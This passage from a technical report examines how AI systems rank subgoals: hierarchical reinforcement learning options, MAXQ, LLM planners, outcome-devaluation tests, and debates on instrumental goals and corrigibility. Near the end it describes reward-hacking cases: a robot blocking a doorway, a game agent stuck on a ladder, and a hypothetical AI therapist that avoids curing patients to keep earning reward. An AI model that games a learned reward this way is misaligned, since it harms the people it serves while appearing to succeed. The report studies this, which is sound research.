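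Eckersley (2019) doubts that a weighted sum is the right aim. He argues that when a system has several objectives that can't be reduced to one another, trying to combine them into a single utility function leads to practical and conceptual problems. His main examples come from ethics, where several theorems show that no formal ranking of populations satisfies every strong moral intuition. Weighing a battery against a blocked aisle is less difficult, and a rough exchange rate is often good enough.

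Engineers who accept that scores are comparable still have to decide whether to add them up. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) study a family of ways to combine scores, called p-means. A p-mean is the p-th root of the average of the scores' p-th powers. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average (utilitarian welfare), as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean (Nash welfare), and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score (egalitarian welfare). The table applies these measures to three plans for the robot.

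| Delivery score | Aisle score | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | **6.5** | 3.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | **4.6** | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Each measure leads to a different plan, even though the modules' scores are the same. *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies this kind of choice to training language models with several objectives, where one option is to maximise the lowest-scoring objective.

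The egalitarian measure can also give a robot a reason to toss a coin. Suppose one job earns 10 points for delivering and none for clearing, and another earns the reverse. If the robot rates plans by the lower of the two expected scores, each job rates 0 and an even toss between them rates 5. Tossing is then strictly better than both of its possible results, which no expected utility function allows. A robot that tosses a coin for this reason is comparing outcomes, though an observer could easily think it isn't.

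Kim and colleagues' algorithms produce a small portfolio of policies rather than trying to find the correct value of p. For every p up to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio is close to the best, and a decision-maker then picks one. Their stakeholders are people affected by a policy, but the method would work equally well for subgoals. Whoever picked the policy would then make the final trade-off, and the robot would only carry it out.

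## Choosing among options in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Hierarchical reinforcement learning lets a system choose a whole behaviour, such as recharging, which then controls the individual movements. A warehouse robot that instead compared its jobs again after every turn of its wheels would spend much of its time choosing. Choosing whole behaviours lets a system compare long stretches of the future with little computation. Some designs never make this comparison, though, and others make it in a part of the system that can't act on the result.

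### What an option is worth

Such a behaviour is usually called an option. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three parts: the states in which it may start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping condition that gives the chance of stopping in each state. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning.) In one of the paper's examples, a robot's option for docking with its charger can start wherever the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A single movement counts as an option that lasts one step. An option can also stop after a fixed time if its stopping condition can use the history since it started.

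Suppose the robot starts option o in state s, and the option runs for k steps and stops in state s′. If the robot chooses as well as it can afterwards, the value of the option is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × max Q(s′, o′) ].

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards at each step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over every option o′ that can start in s′, and E is the average over possible outcomes.

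Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Recharging takes three steps, earns nothing on the way and leaves the robot in a state worth 20, so the value of recharging is 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58. Delivering earns 10 on the second step and leaves the robot with a flat battery, a state worth 0, so the value of delivering is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot recharges because that option has the higher value. If the charged state were worth only 10, recharging would have a value of 7.29 and the robot would deliver instead.

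This selector compares outcomes, acts on the comparison and changes its choice when the outcomes change, so it has most of the marks of a preference. But the 20 is only a forecast of reward from later deliveries, so the ranking of recharging depends entirely on that reward. If the parcels stopped coming, neither the charged state nor recharging would be worth anything.

The discount factor also affects which option the robot chooses. With the value of the charged state fixed at 20, recharging has the higher value only if 20γ³ is more than 10γ, which requires γ to be above about 0.71. Engineers often choose a discount factor because it makes learning work well, but the choice also helps determine how the robot ranks its jobs.

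A selector can only rank the options it has. Sutton, Precup and Singh tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options for walking to each hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, these options let the system plan room by room, and it had accurate values for every cell after two rounds of calculation. With single steps, the accurate region grew by only one cell per round. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the system needed single steps as well to produce a complete plan, because the hallway options all ended in hallways.

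### Values that nobody uses

The definition of an option doesn't specify how the system must choose among options. A selector can follow a typed list, take the options in turn or toss a coin. An engineer can still calculate what each option is worth under such a selector. If the robot tosses a coin for its next job and chooses well afterwards, its expected return is (14.58 + 9)/2 = 11.79, but the result of the toss doesn't depend on that figure.

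A system can even contain these values without their affecting what it does. In another of their experiments, Sutton, Precup and Singh had a system move at random, one step at a time. It learned accurate values for the hallway options from fragments of its movements, without ever selecting an option. The values ranked the options by expected reward, but the ranking had no influence on the system's movements, so it lacked the mark of causation. Connecting the values to the selector would give the ranking that mark without changing the values.

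### One reward for everything

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a way to learn the options as well as the choice among them. A programmer specifies only the number of options. The system then uses the task's reward to learn which option to select, and adjusts each option's policy and stopping condition to increase the total reward.

The stopping conditions depend on a comparison called the advantage:

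A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s).

Q(s, o) is the value of continuing the current option, and V(s) is the value of letting the selector choose again. The advantage is Q(s, o) − V(s). Learning makes the option less likely to stop in states where the advantage is positive and more likely to stop where it is negative.

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four rooms environment, where a third of movements went the wrong way. After 1,000 attempts, they moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in the lower right room. Option-critic recovered faster, on average over 350 runs, than two learning methods without options. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, although nothing in its programming marked doorways as useful.

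Option-critic chooses by comparing outcomes, and its choices respond to information, though only through new experience. When the goal moves, the system adjusts only after failing to reach it in the old place. But its options are different ways of earning the same reward, so they have no goals of their own that could conflict. Any trade-off between parcels and a clear aisle must already be part of that reward.

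An agent trained on only one reward may eventually have no options left to choose among. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained only for total reward tend to disappear, because single actions are enough to solve any such task optimally. It adds that a penalty for switching between options can prevent this.

### Subtasks that ignore their parent

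In the MAXQ method, a programmer divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and the system learns a policy for each. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* illustrates the method with a taxi on a small grid. The taxi loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. The main subtasks are fetching and delivering the passenger, and both use a third subtask for driving to a given place.

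MAXQ divides the value of an action into two parts. If subtask i calls a smaller subtask a in state s, then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a),

where V is the reward expected while a runs and C is the discounted reward expected from then until i is complete. Suppose the taxi is one move from its passenger and, after picking them up, seven moves from their destination. Fetching the passenger takes two actions, so V is −2. Delivering them takes eight more and earns 20, so C is 12, and the total is 10. Unlike the summed scores of competing modules, these numbers belong to successive parts of the same journey.

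The agent learns the best policy for each subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks below it. Dietterich calls the result recursively optimal. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best one the hierarchy allows for the whole task, and it may require some subtasks to use policies that are not the best for those subtasks alone.

Dietterich's example is a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. It loses 1 point for each move. The goal is two moves away from just outside the upper door and six from just outside the lower door. If the subtask is only to leave the room, the robot goes to the nearer door. Suppose it can get through the upper door in three moves and the lower door in two. It then takes the lower door and reaches the goal in eight moves instead of five.

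The programmer can fix this by adding a pseudo-reward, an extra score based on where a subtask ends. Scores of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one would make the robot take the better route. But the programmer has to guess those numbers or run a further procedure to find them. In practice, Dietterich gave every acceptable ending a score of 0 and every other ending a large penalty.

Carelessly defined subtasks can lengthen the robot's route or even trap it in a loop. If the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room counts as finished whenever the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, the robot may go back through the nearest door. The first subtask then sends it out again, and it can repeat this forever, completing subtasks without reaching the goal.

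One reason to accept these risks is that subtasks are easy to reuse when they ignore their context. The taxi can learn once how to drive to a place and use the same policy whether or not it has a passenger. It can also ignore the passenger's destination while fetching them, so it has much less to learn.

MAXQ compares outcomes at every level, but the rankings at different levels can conflict. In the robot with two doors, the main task's values rate the upper exit four points higher, while the subtask values the exits equally and its policy takes the nearer one. The main task can only call the subtask and wait for it to finish, so its ranking of the exits has no effect on which door the robot uses. Pseudo-rewards can widen the conflict. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that the MAXQ learning algorithm keeps two value estimates for each subtask. One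 includes the pseudo-reward and shapes the subtask's policy, while the other leaves it out and measures what the subtask contributes to the larger task. Someone who saw the robot use the lower door would learn about the subtask's ranking and could easily mistake it for the whole system's.

### Bonuses that respect the reward

Many methods train an option on its own reward, such as a point for reaching a doorway, and ignore the main reward while the option runs. A charging option trained this way might drive straight through a puddle because a detour would delay its point. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) proposed that an option should also collect the main reward along the way. When the option stops, it should receive the estimated value of the state it reached, plus a bonus for some feature of that state, such as being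 in a doorway.

They tested the idea in two rooms joined by a hallway, with the start in one room and the goal in the other. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step in a field between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route went around the field and had a discounted value of 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.843 from the start. An option trained only to reach the hallway as quickly as possible went through the field, while a reward-respecting option went around it.

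The researchers then gave a planner accurate models of its single actions and one of these options. The planner eventually found the best policy in every case. Compared with using single actions alone, it was much faster with the reward-respecting option but slower with the shortest-path option, because every extra option takes time to consider and the shortest-path option was rarely part of a good route.

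The larger the bonus, the less the reward influenced the option's behaviour. With a bonus weight of 1, the option avoided the field. At 10 its behaviour was intermediate, and at 100 it took the shortest path. At 0.1, once the option was in the second room, it headed more directly for the goal instead of turning back towards the hallway.

Suppose the warehouse robot can reach its charger in 8 steps through a puddle, with a penalty of about 1 point, or in 12 steps by a dry route. Arriving four steps earlier increases the discounted value of the charging bonus by (0.99⁷ − 0.99¹¹) ≈ 0.037 times the bonus. With a bonus of 1, the robot gains less than 0.04 points by taking the puddle route, which is less than the penalty. With a bonus of 100, it gains about 3.7 points, which is more than the penalty. A programmer who chose 100 just to make sure that the robot learned to charge would also have made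 it go through the puddle.

In a larger test with four rooms and unreliable movements, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions (which the researchers derived from the layout of the rooms without regard to reward), and option-critic's options. Planning with single actions alone started slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value than all the others, though the researchers thought the difference might not be meaningful. Option-critic had learned to reach the goal well, but the test was hard for it because planning used values from all over the grid, and its values were accurate only in places it usually visited.

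Reward-respecting subtasks bring the parts of a system closer to a single ranking, because the charging option and the selector both count the penalty for a puddle. Their valuations still differ by the amount of the bonus. This difference is deliberate, because without a bonus the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and the option would probably add nothing new.

### Stubborn and fickle robots

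Two robots with the same values can behave differently if they reconsider at different times. Suppose each has taken one of the three steps needed to recharge. Carrying on is now worth 0.9² × 20 = 16.2. A new parcel arrives that would earn 20 points on the second step, so delivering it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. A robot that reconsiders at every step will turn round to deliver the parcel, while one that finishes each option before choosing again will carry on to the charger.

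A system usually does better if it can reconsider its choice of option partway through without penalty. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that a system never does worse by interrupting an option whenever switching has a higher value than continuing, and that it does better from any starting point where such an interruption might occur. The proof starts with a system that interrupts once and then returns to its old behaviour, which loses nothing because it switches only when switching is worth more. Repeating the argument covers all later interruptions. In one test, a simulated vehicle had seven options, each of which drove it to a different landmark. It took 600 steps to reach its goal when it had to complete each option it chose, and 474 when it could switch before reaching a landmark. The best possible route took 425.

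The theorem assumes that the values are correct and that switching carries no penalty. In practice, estimates are noisy. If recharging and delivering are both worth about 15, and sensor noise moves each estimate up and down by half a point, a robot that always pursues whichever has the higher estimate may keep switching between them and finish neither.

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) add a cost, η, for switching from one option to another. They think of it as the cost of deliberation, since choosing an option may take a lot of computation while following one takes little. If an option has probability κ of continuing at each step, the average cost per step is η(1 − γκ). With γ at 0.9, an option that stops after every step incurs η per step, while one that continues nine times out of ten incurs 0.19η.

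In the learning rule, η becomes a margin that favours the current option. If the recharging robot switches only for an improvement of at least 2.5 points, it ignores the new parcel, which offers an improvement of only 1.8. If the parcel had been there before the robot started either job, the robot would have compared 18 with 14.58 and delivered it. Ignoring the parcel therefore doesn't show that the robot ranks recharging above the delivery.

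A margin can also make a complete ranking look as if it has a gap. A robot with a large margin has a number for every option, so its ranking is complete. But while it is doing one job, it ignores a small improvement in the other, as an agent with a preferential gap might. Engineers can tell the difference by offering the improvement when no option is running.

Whether the margin reflects a preference depends on why it is there. If turning round uses battery charge, a robot that compares outcomes should take that into account. If engineers added the margin to make the robot's behaviour tidier, its choice between two jobs depends on which it happened to start first, and its ranking is less stable than one would infer from its stored values.

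*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies option-critic's stopping rule to mixture-of-experts language models, which activate only some of their sub-networks, or "experts", for each piece of text. The rule keeps the current selection of experts if its value is higher than the expected value of a new one. This comparison of outcomes guides a choice, but experts are parts of a network and needn't correspond to subgoals. A model could rank selections of experts without ranking anything in the world outside it.

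### Choosing by reliability

A system may also have several ways of estimating the value of the same action, and has to decide which estimate to use. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that animal brains do this by comparing how reliable the estimates are.

The model has two controllers. One plans by working through the likely consequences of each action. The other learns a single number for each action from experience and keeps no record of what the action leads to. These numbers are quick to use, but they don't change when the outcome changes in value, which makes this controller a model of habit.

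For each action, the model uses whichever controller's estimate has the smaller variance, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and then becomes ill after eating that food. The planning controller might now value pressing the lever at 0.2, with a variance of 0.03, while the habit controller still values it at 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. The model uses 0.8, so the rat will probably keep pressing. If the variances were swapped, it would use 0.2. The size of the values matters only in the next step, when the model compares different actions and is more likely to choose those with higher values.

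Planning makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are more certain early in training. But each extra step of planning introduces errors, so after long training, the stored value of an action several steps from the reward can become more reliable than an estimate from planning. The model therefore predicts that rats will form habits after long training on a simple task, especially for early actions in a sequence. If they have to learn two actions for two different foods, they get less experience with each, and planning should continue to control their behavior.

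Experiments broadly fit these predictions. After moderate training, rats pressed the lever less once the food had lost its value, but after extensive training on one action they kept pressing. Rats trained with two actions and two foods remained sensitive to the loss of value even after extensive training. The evidence about actions close to the reward is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues rely on, rats still adjusted how often they entered the food tray, but the effect was significant only when the researchers combined several groups of animals.

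There is also some evidence that the balance between model-based and model-free control can shift in people. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex and found that people relied less on planning. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

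The evidence from brain damage in rats is harder to interpret than it looks because, as *Hierarchical Action Control* points out, an animal may fail to respond to a change in the food's value when it can't retrieve or use what it has learned. Its behaviour then looks like a habit but isn't one. This weakens the case for two competing controllers, but a system could still arbitrate between two such controllers.

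Daw and colleagues stress that both controllers pursue the same ends, so choosing between them requires no trade-off between ends. The variances measure how far each estimate can be trusted, not whether food is better than water. A warehouse robot with two maps could use the same method to choose sensibly between their estimates of a delivery time without preferring either map. The robot would still have to compare its jobs, and when it relied on a stored value, it might keep driving to a charger that it had good reason to believe was broken.

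### Language models that hand out subtasks

Engineers increasingly use a language model to choose among options. Google's SayCan robot (2022) was an early example. Its language model scored each of the robot's skills by how likely the skill's description was as the next step in following an instruction. A separate learned function estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. The system multiplied the two numbers and picked the skill with the highest result.

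If a warehouse robot worked this way, its language model might score "pick up the parcel" at 0.6 and "drive to the charger" at 0.3. If the robot had a 20 per cent chance of picking up the parcel and a 90 per cent chance of reaching the charger, the products would be 0.12 and 0.27, so it would go to the charger. The language model's score measures how well a step fits the instruction, and the other number is a forecast of success, so neither measures how good the outcome would be. The robot would compare its skills and respond to some kinds of information, but it could make the same choice whether the parcel held medicine or packing paper, unless the difference affected the language model's score.

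Later systems put more of the hierarchy inside the models. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025), a model for household robots, first writes a short description of the next subtask and then produces the movements for it. People had labelled the subtasks in some of its training examples. A model that learns to choose subtasks from such labels can reproduce sensible priorities without estimating what would happen under different priorities.

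Planners for office work assign subtasks to other language models. In a research system that Anthropic described in 2025, a lead model splits a question into parts, gives them to subagents and decides whether their findings are sufficient. Its instructions included rules about effort, such as using one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding and more than ten subagents for complex research. So the engineers determined part of the arbitration through written rules. The lead model still had to judge which questions were complex and which leads deserved more work, and we can't tell how it did so from its instructions alone.

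Training can also shape the planner directly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (2026) can direct up to 100 subagents. Moonshot trained the coordinating model by reinforcement learning while keeping the subagents fixed. Because coordinators tended to revert to working one step at a time, the company added a reward for running subagents in parallel and phased it out during training. Option-critic has a similar problem, in that the upper level of its hierarchy disappears unless something in the training preserves it. If a coordinator still split up too many jobs after such training, that might be an effect of the reward rather than a judgement that splitting them would give better results.

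A planner's explanation of its priorities is weak evidence of how it chooses, because the costs models reported in the diagnosis experiments matched their decisions poorly. Engineers could instead test the planner much as psychologists test rats. They could let it divide a project into a market survey, a budget and a slide presentation, then tell it that the client has cancelled the presentation. A planner that compares outcomes should reassign the subagents working on the presentation, including any that were only collecting pictures for the slides. If it drops the presentation but keeps collecting pictures, the value of that subtask no longer depends on what the pictures were for. The engineers should also shuffle the subtasks, because some language models pick tasks partly by their position in a list.

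## Whether a ranking of means is a preference of the system

Cancelling the presentation is a version of a test that psychologists have used on rats since the early 1980s, in which they change what an outcome is worth to the animal and watch whether its choices change. The test is useful for any system that does rank its subgoals, because the ranking can have several sources. A warehouse robot might rank charging above clearing the aisle because it cares about a full battery, because a full battery helps it deliver parcels, or because its engineers typed the jobs in that order.

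A ranking that depends on something else can still be a preference. Someone who would rather see the dentist than have another week of toothache does prefer the dentist, but only for the sake of her teeth. If the pain goes away, she will probably cancel the appointment.

### Spoiling the reward

The psychologist Christopher Adams first reported in 1982 that long training can turn a rat's lever pressing into a habit. In his experiment, some rats earned 100 food rewards and others 500. Adams then made some rats from each group dislike the food by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. When these rats returned to the lever, only those that had earned 100 rewards pressed it less.

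The lever delivered no food during the final test, so a rat could not learn to stop pressing by tasting food it no longer wanted. *Investigating habits* explains that a change in the food's value should directly affect pressing only if the rat connects the lever with that particular food. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call behaviour goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. If the rat keeps pressing after the food has lost its value, the pressing is a habit.

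Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of practice. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewards can create a habit in rats when the lever is always available. But rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards. With tones, rats formed a habit if every tone brought at least one reward, but not if only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions once they can count on the result. A surprise reward or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again, so the animal seems to retain its knowledge of the outcome even when it isn't using that knowledge.

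Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tried the test on a sequence of two actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and then press a lever for a drink, or to do the two in the opposite order. After a single session with sugar water as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to develop an aversion to the sugar. The next day, when no drinks were given, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much.

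In a follow-up experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats did less of the first action too. The first action had kept its appeal after the drink lost its own, until the rats tasted the drink again and found that they no longer liked it.

### Stored rankings

A learned selector can lag in much the same way if it stores only a number for each job, like the habit controller in Daw, Niv and Dayan's model. Suppose the warehouse robot has to clear the aisle before it can deliver a parcel. Delivering earns 10 and ends the task, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, so the stored values settle at 10 for delivering and 9 for clearing. Then the customer goes out of business and deliveries earn nothing. Each time the robot does a job, it moves that job's value a tenth of the way towards what the job has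 just brought. For clearing, that is 0.9 times the stored value of delivering. After n trips, the stored values are

delivering: 10 × 0.9ⁿ, clearing: (9 + n) × 0.9ⁿ.

After seven trips, the value of delivering has fallen to 4.8, while the value of clearing is still 7.7. From the second trip on, the robot assigns clearing a higher value than delivering, although clearing never earned anything and was only a way to deliver. The value of clearing is an old forecast of reward from parcels, and it is slowly falling. An engineer who read these values might wrongly conclude that the robot cares about tidy aisles.

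A robot that planned ahead would drop both jobs as soon as it learned that parcels were worthless. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes an intermediate method that stores predictions of where each action leads and combines them with the current worth of those outcomes. A robot using this method would store a prediction of 0.9 deliveries for clearing, so the value of clearing would fall from 0.9 × 10 to 0.9 × 0 at once. But if somebody bricked up the loading bay, the stored prediction would be wrong until the robot learned a new one. Engineers would have to change the route as well as the reward to distinguish this robot from a planner.

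Carrying on after a devaluation doesn't always indicate a habit, either. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried and failed five times to create habits in people through long training. In some other studies, most participants kept working for a snack after eating their fill of it, even after little training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected these people still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. They used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one day, and far fewer people carried on than in the snack studies. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

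Engineers should take the same care with a robot. If it keeps clearing the aisle after they cut the reward for parcels, the change may not have reached it yet, or it may need a clear aisle to get to its charger.

### The cake and the restaurant

In January 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an instrumental goal is a different kind of goal from a final goal, because it comes with limits on how the system may pursue it. So far in this report, an instrumental goal has seemed to be a final goal whose value comes from another goal.

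In their first example, a cook wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else, so it doesn't matter if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the cook has no cocoa, so getting some becomes an instrumental goal. Melting the oven or smashing the eggs while getting the cocoa would prevent the cake from being baked. Getting cocoa is worth doing only in ways that leave the rest of the recipe possible.

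The second example is a restaurant where all the cooks care only about its long-term success. When a customer orders a cake, baking it is an instrumental goal too. Nobody knows what tomorrow's customers will want, so the cook avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that future dishes might need. Other cooks are working too, so the cook puts the remaining eggs where the others will look for them.

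Clean plates, counter space and money help with many goals, so by a familiar argument about power, a cook whose final goal was one cake might take them all. But a cook who bakes the cake to help the restaurant has a reason to keep them available to everyone. Wentworth and Lorell think this restraint resembles corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether a mind needs a final goal at all. It must be able to handle instrumental goals anyway, so perhaps its highest goals could be instrumental too. Such a mind would try not to interfere with the things most goals require, no matter whose goals they are. They present this as a research idea, and nobody has yet worked out exactly what the limits are.

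One commenter objected that the cooks already share an end. Any two agents that know they are working for the same thing will want to coordinate, so the cooks' consideration for each other doesn't need a special theory of instrumental goals. It also doesn't extend beyond the kitchen, since the restaurant's success gives a cook no reason to be considerate to a taxi driver in another city. The commenter expected that a mind with no final goal would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything. Wentworth replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other goals, and would leave the batteries where others could use them.

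The commenter grew more interested in the idea but still doubted that limits alone would be enough. A cook with a final goal can check whether a doubtful step helps the restaurant, and a corrigible assistant can ask the person in charge. A mind with only limits can do neither. It may find ways around its limits if they are loose, or hardly be able to act if they are strict. Another reader pointed out that a restaurant sometimes closes for renovation, which temporarily stops every cook's current work. A rule against obstructing other subgoals would forbid the renovation, even though it might be best for the restaurant.

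A third suggestion was to replace limits with prices. The system could put an internal price on each hour of robot time or unit of battery charge, and each subgoal would have to be worth at least as much as the resources it took from the others. This is probably more practical than a list of prohibitions. But the right prices depend on how much the various uses are worth, so something still has to assign values to the subgoals.

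### Goals in a circle

Another commenter pictured goals as points on a diagram, with an arrow from each goal to whatever it serves. A final goal has no arrow leading from it. If a mind has finitely many goals and none of them is final, following the arrows must eventually lead back to a goal already visited. In the simplest case, the mind wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A.

Suppose the warehouse robot charges in order to deliver, and delivers in order to earn credits that it can spend only on charging. If each job's value is 0.9 times the value of the job it leads to, charging is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times itself, so both jobs must be worth zero. Without discounting, they could have any value, as long as it is the same for both. The circle gives the robot no reason to start in either case.

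People play games with the same structure, killing monsters to gain experience and gaining experience to kill bigger monsters. The commenter thought that such circles depend on something outside them, such as a basic desire for achievement.

The mind Wentworth and Lorell describe could get its tasks from other people, and the limits would govern only how it carried them out. It would then have plenty to do, but the value of its work would come from the people who set the tasks, and its ranking of subgoals would follow from what they wanted.

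### Whether the top goal stays fixed

*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* questions the assumption, common in writing about advanced AI, that such a system would have a final goal that never changes. The essay starts from the fact that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities) would succeed through abilities that serve subgoals, like inferring what people are thinking or finding simple hypotheses. It asks why anyone should expect a separate final goal to direct these abilities if nothing the system discovers through them can change that goal.

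One answer is that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he doesn't want people killed. This explains how a fixed goal could last, but it doesn't explain how the goal became fixed in the first place.

Another commenter compared an agent whose goals keep changing to Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, or the two might agree on a compromise so that they stop undoing each other's work. Either way, the goals become more stable. The argument is plausible for an agent that can foresee its own changes and prevent them. It doesn't apply to the robot on a rota, which switches from delivering to clearing on schedule and doesn't try to prevent the switch during either slot.

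A practical problem may also change what a person values. Someone who has always tried to be kind and not steal may find that neither rule helps her choose between two charities. She may adopt a broader principle, then restrict it wherever it conflicts with the rules she already had.

Richard Ngo doubts that the distinction between instrumental and final goals is deep. Ngo compares goals to genes. Plants have kept the genes for chlorophyll almost unchanged for a very long time, and many later genes help to pass them on. We could call the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the later ones "instrumental", and doing so would even give us some correct predictions. But the chlorophyll genes differ only in that they came earlier and are now hard to replace, because so much else depends on them. Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People form strategies for satisfying early desires, and those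 strategies become values that produce strategies of their own. We can then describe goals by which ones control others and which are easiest to replace.

Critics objected that many people work at a job for years without coming to love it, and that some people love an activity the first time they try it. One reader defended the old distinction by noting that a person who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns that it isn't healthy, while someone who likes the taste of chocolate needs no belief about health to keep eating it. This is the devaluation test again, and in the spinach case it clearly shows that she values the food only as a means to health.

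Another reader compared subgoals to employees. A company hires them for a purpose and can dismiss them, but they may end up changing what the company is for. The reader suggested that the founders would prevent this if they could do so without giving anything up. Ngo also compared goals to employees, in reply to someone else who thought that a new goal could only harm the existing ones. He assumed that a system can't create a goal without making it somewhat final, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. That seems too strong for the warehouse robot, which can calculate a route to the charger and discard it on arrival. It is more convincing for learned systems, where a subgoal that training has rewarded thousands of times may be hard to remove.

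### Mistaking a user's means for ends

A system can also acquire goals from people whose means and ends it can't tell apart. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

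In the terms of reinforcement learning, people's choices reflect value as well as reward, because people care about what a situation will lead to. A system that treats every choice as evidence of reward may then give a high reward to situations that are only useful. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

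for some c above 0, some k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c and k allow for differences in units and zero point. The number β is the degree of conflation, so β = 0.1 means one part value to nine parts reward.

Their main example, which translates easily to the warehouse, has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, the robot waits for an urgent order, with a reward of 0 per step. Each time it chooses to move, it has a small chance ε of getting an order and reaching the instrumental state, where it stands in the customer's doorway with the parcel. Blocking the doorway has a reward of −1 per step. Moving from there takes the robot to the final goal, handing over the parcel, which has a large reward M. It then goes back to waiting.

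Suppose M is 20 and an order takes an average of 15 steps to come (ε = 1/15). A robot that always moves needs 17 steps for a round trip and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. That is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which a robot gets by staying in the doorway forever.

The doorway has a low reward but a high value, because a robot already there has saved 15 steps of waiting, each worth 1.12 on average. The values in the table are relative to the waiting state and are what the robot would learn if β were 0.15.

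| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the doorway | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Handing over | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

A robot that maximises its learned reward stays in the doorway with the parcel, even though handing the parcel over has by far the highest learned reward. The robot can hand over a parcel only once every 17 steps, which gives an average learned reward of (1.7 + 19.8)/17 ≈ 1.3 per step, while standing in the doorway gives 1.7 at every step. If it stays there, its true reward averages −1 per step.

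With these numbers, the robot gets stuck once β passes about 0.13. If M is 1,000 and an order takes 100 steps to arrive, a β of just over 0.01 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the best policy under the learned reward the worst possible one under the true reward.

They also show how a common method of learning rewards can produce the mistake. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method models their choices as based on the total reward within each clip. Suppose people also count the value of the state in which a clip ends. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, they differ only in where they end, so people choose by the value of the end state. With enough such comparisons, the method learns the value function in place of the reward,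 which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the warehouse example with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

The theorems about the worst policy cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. But they point to a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns a reward each time a patient resists washing their hands for a minute. It might keep repeating this exercise and never build up to a cure, because the rewards would stop once the patient was cured.

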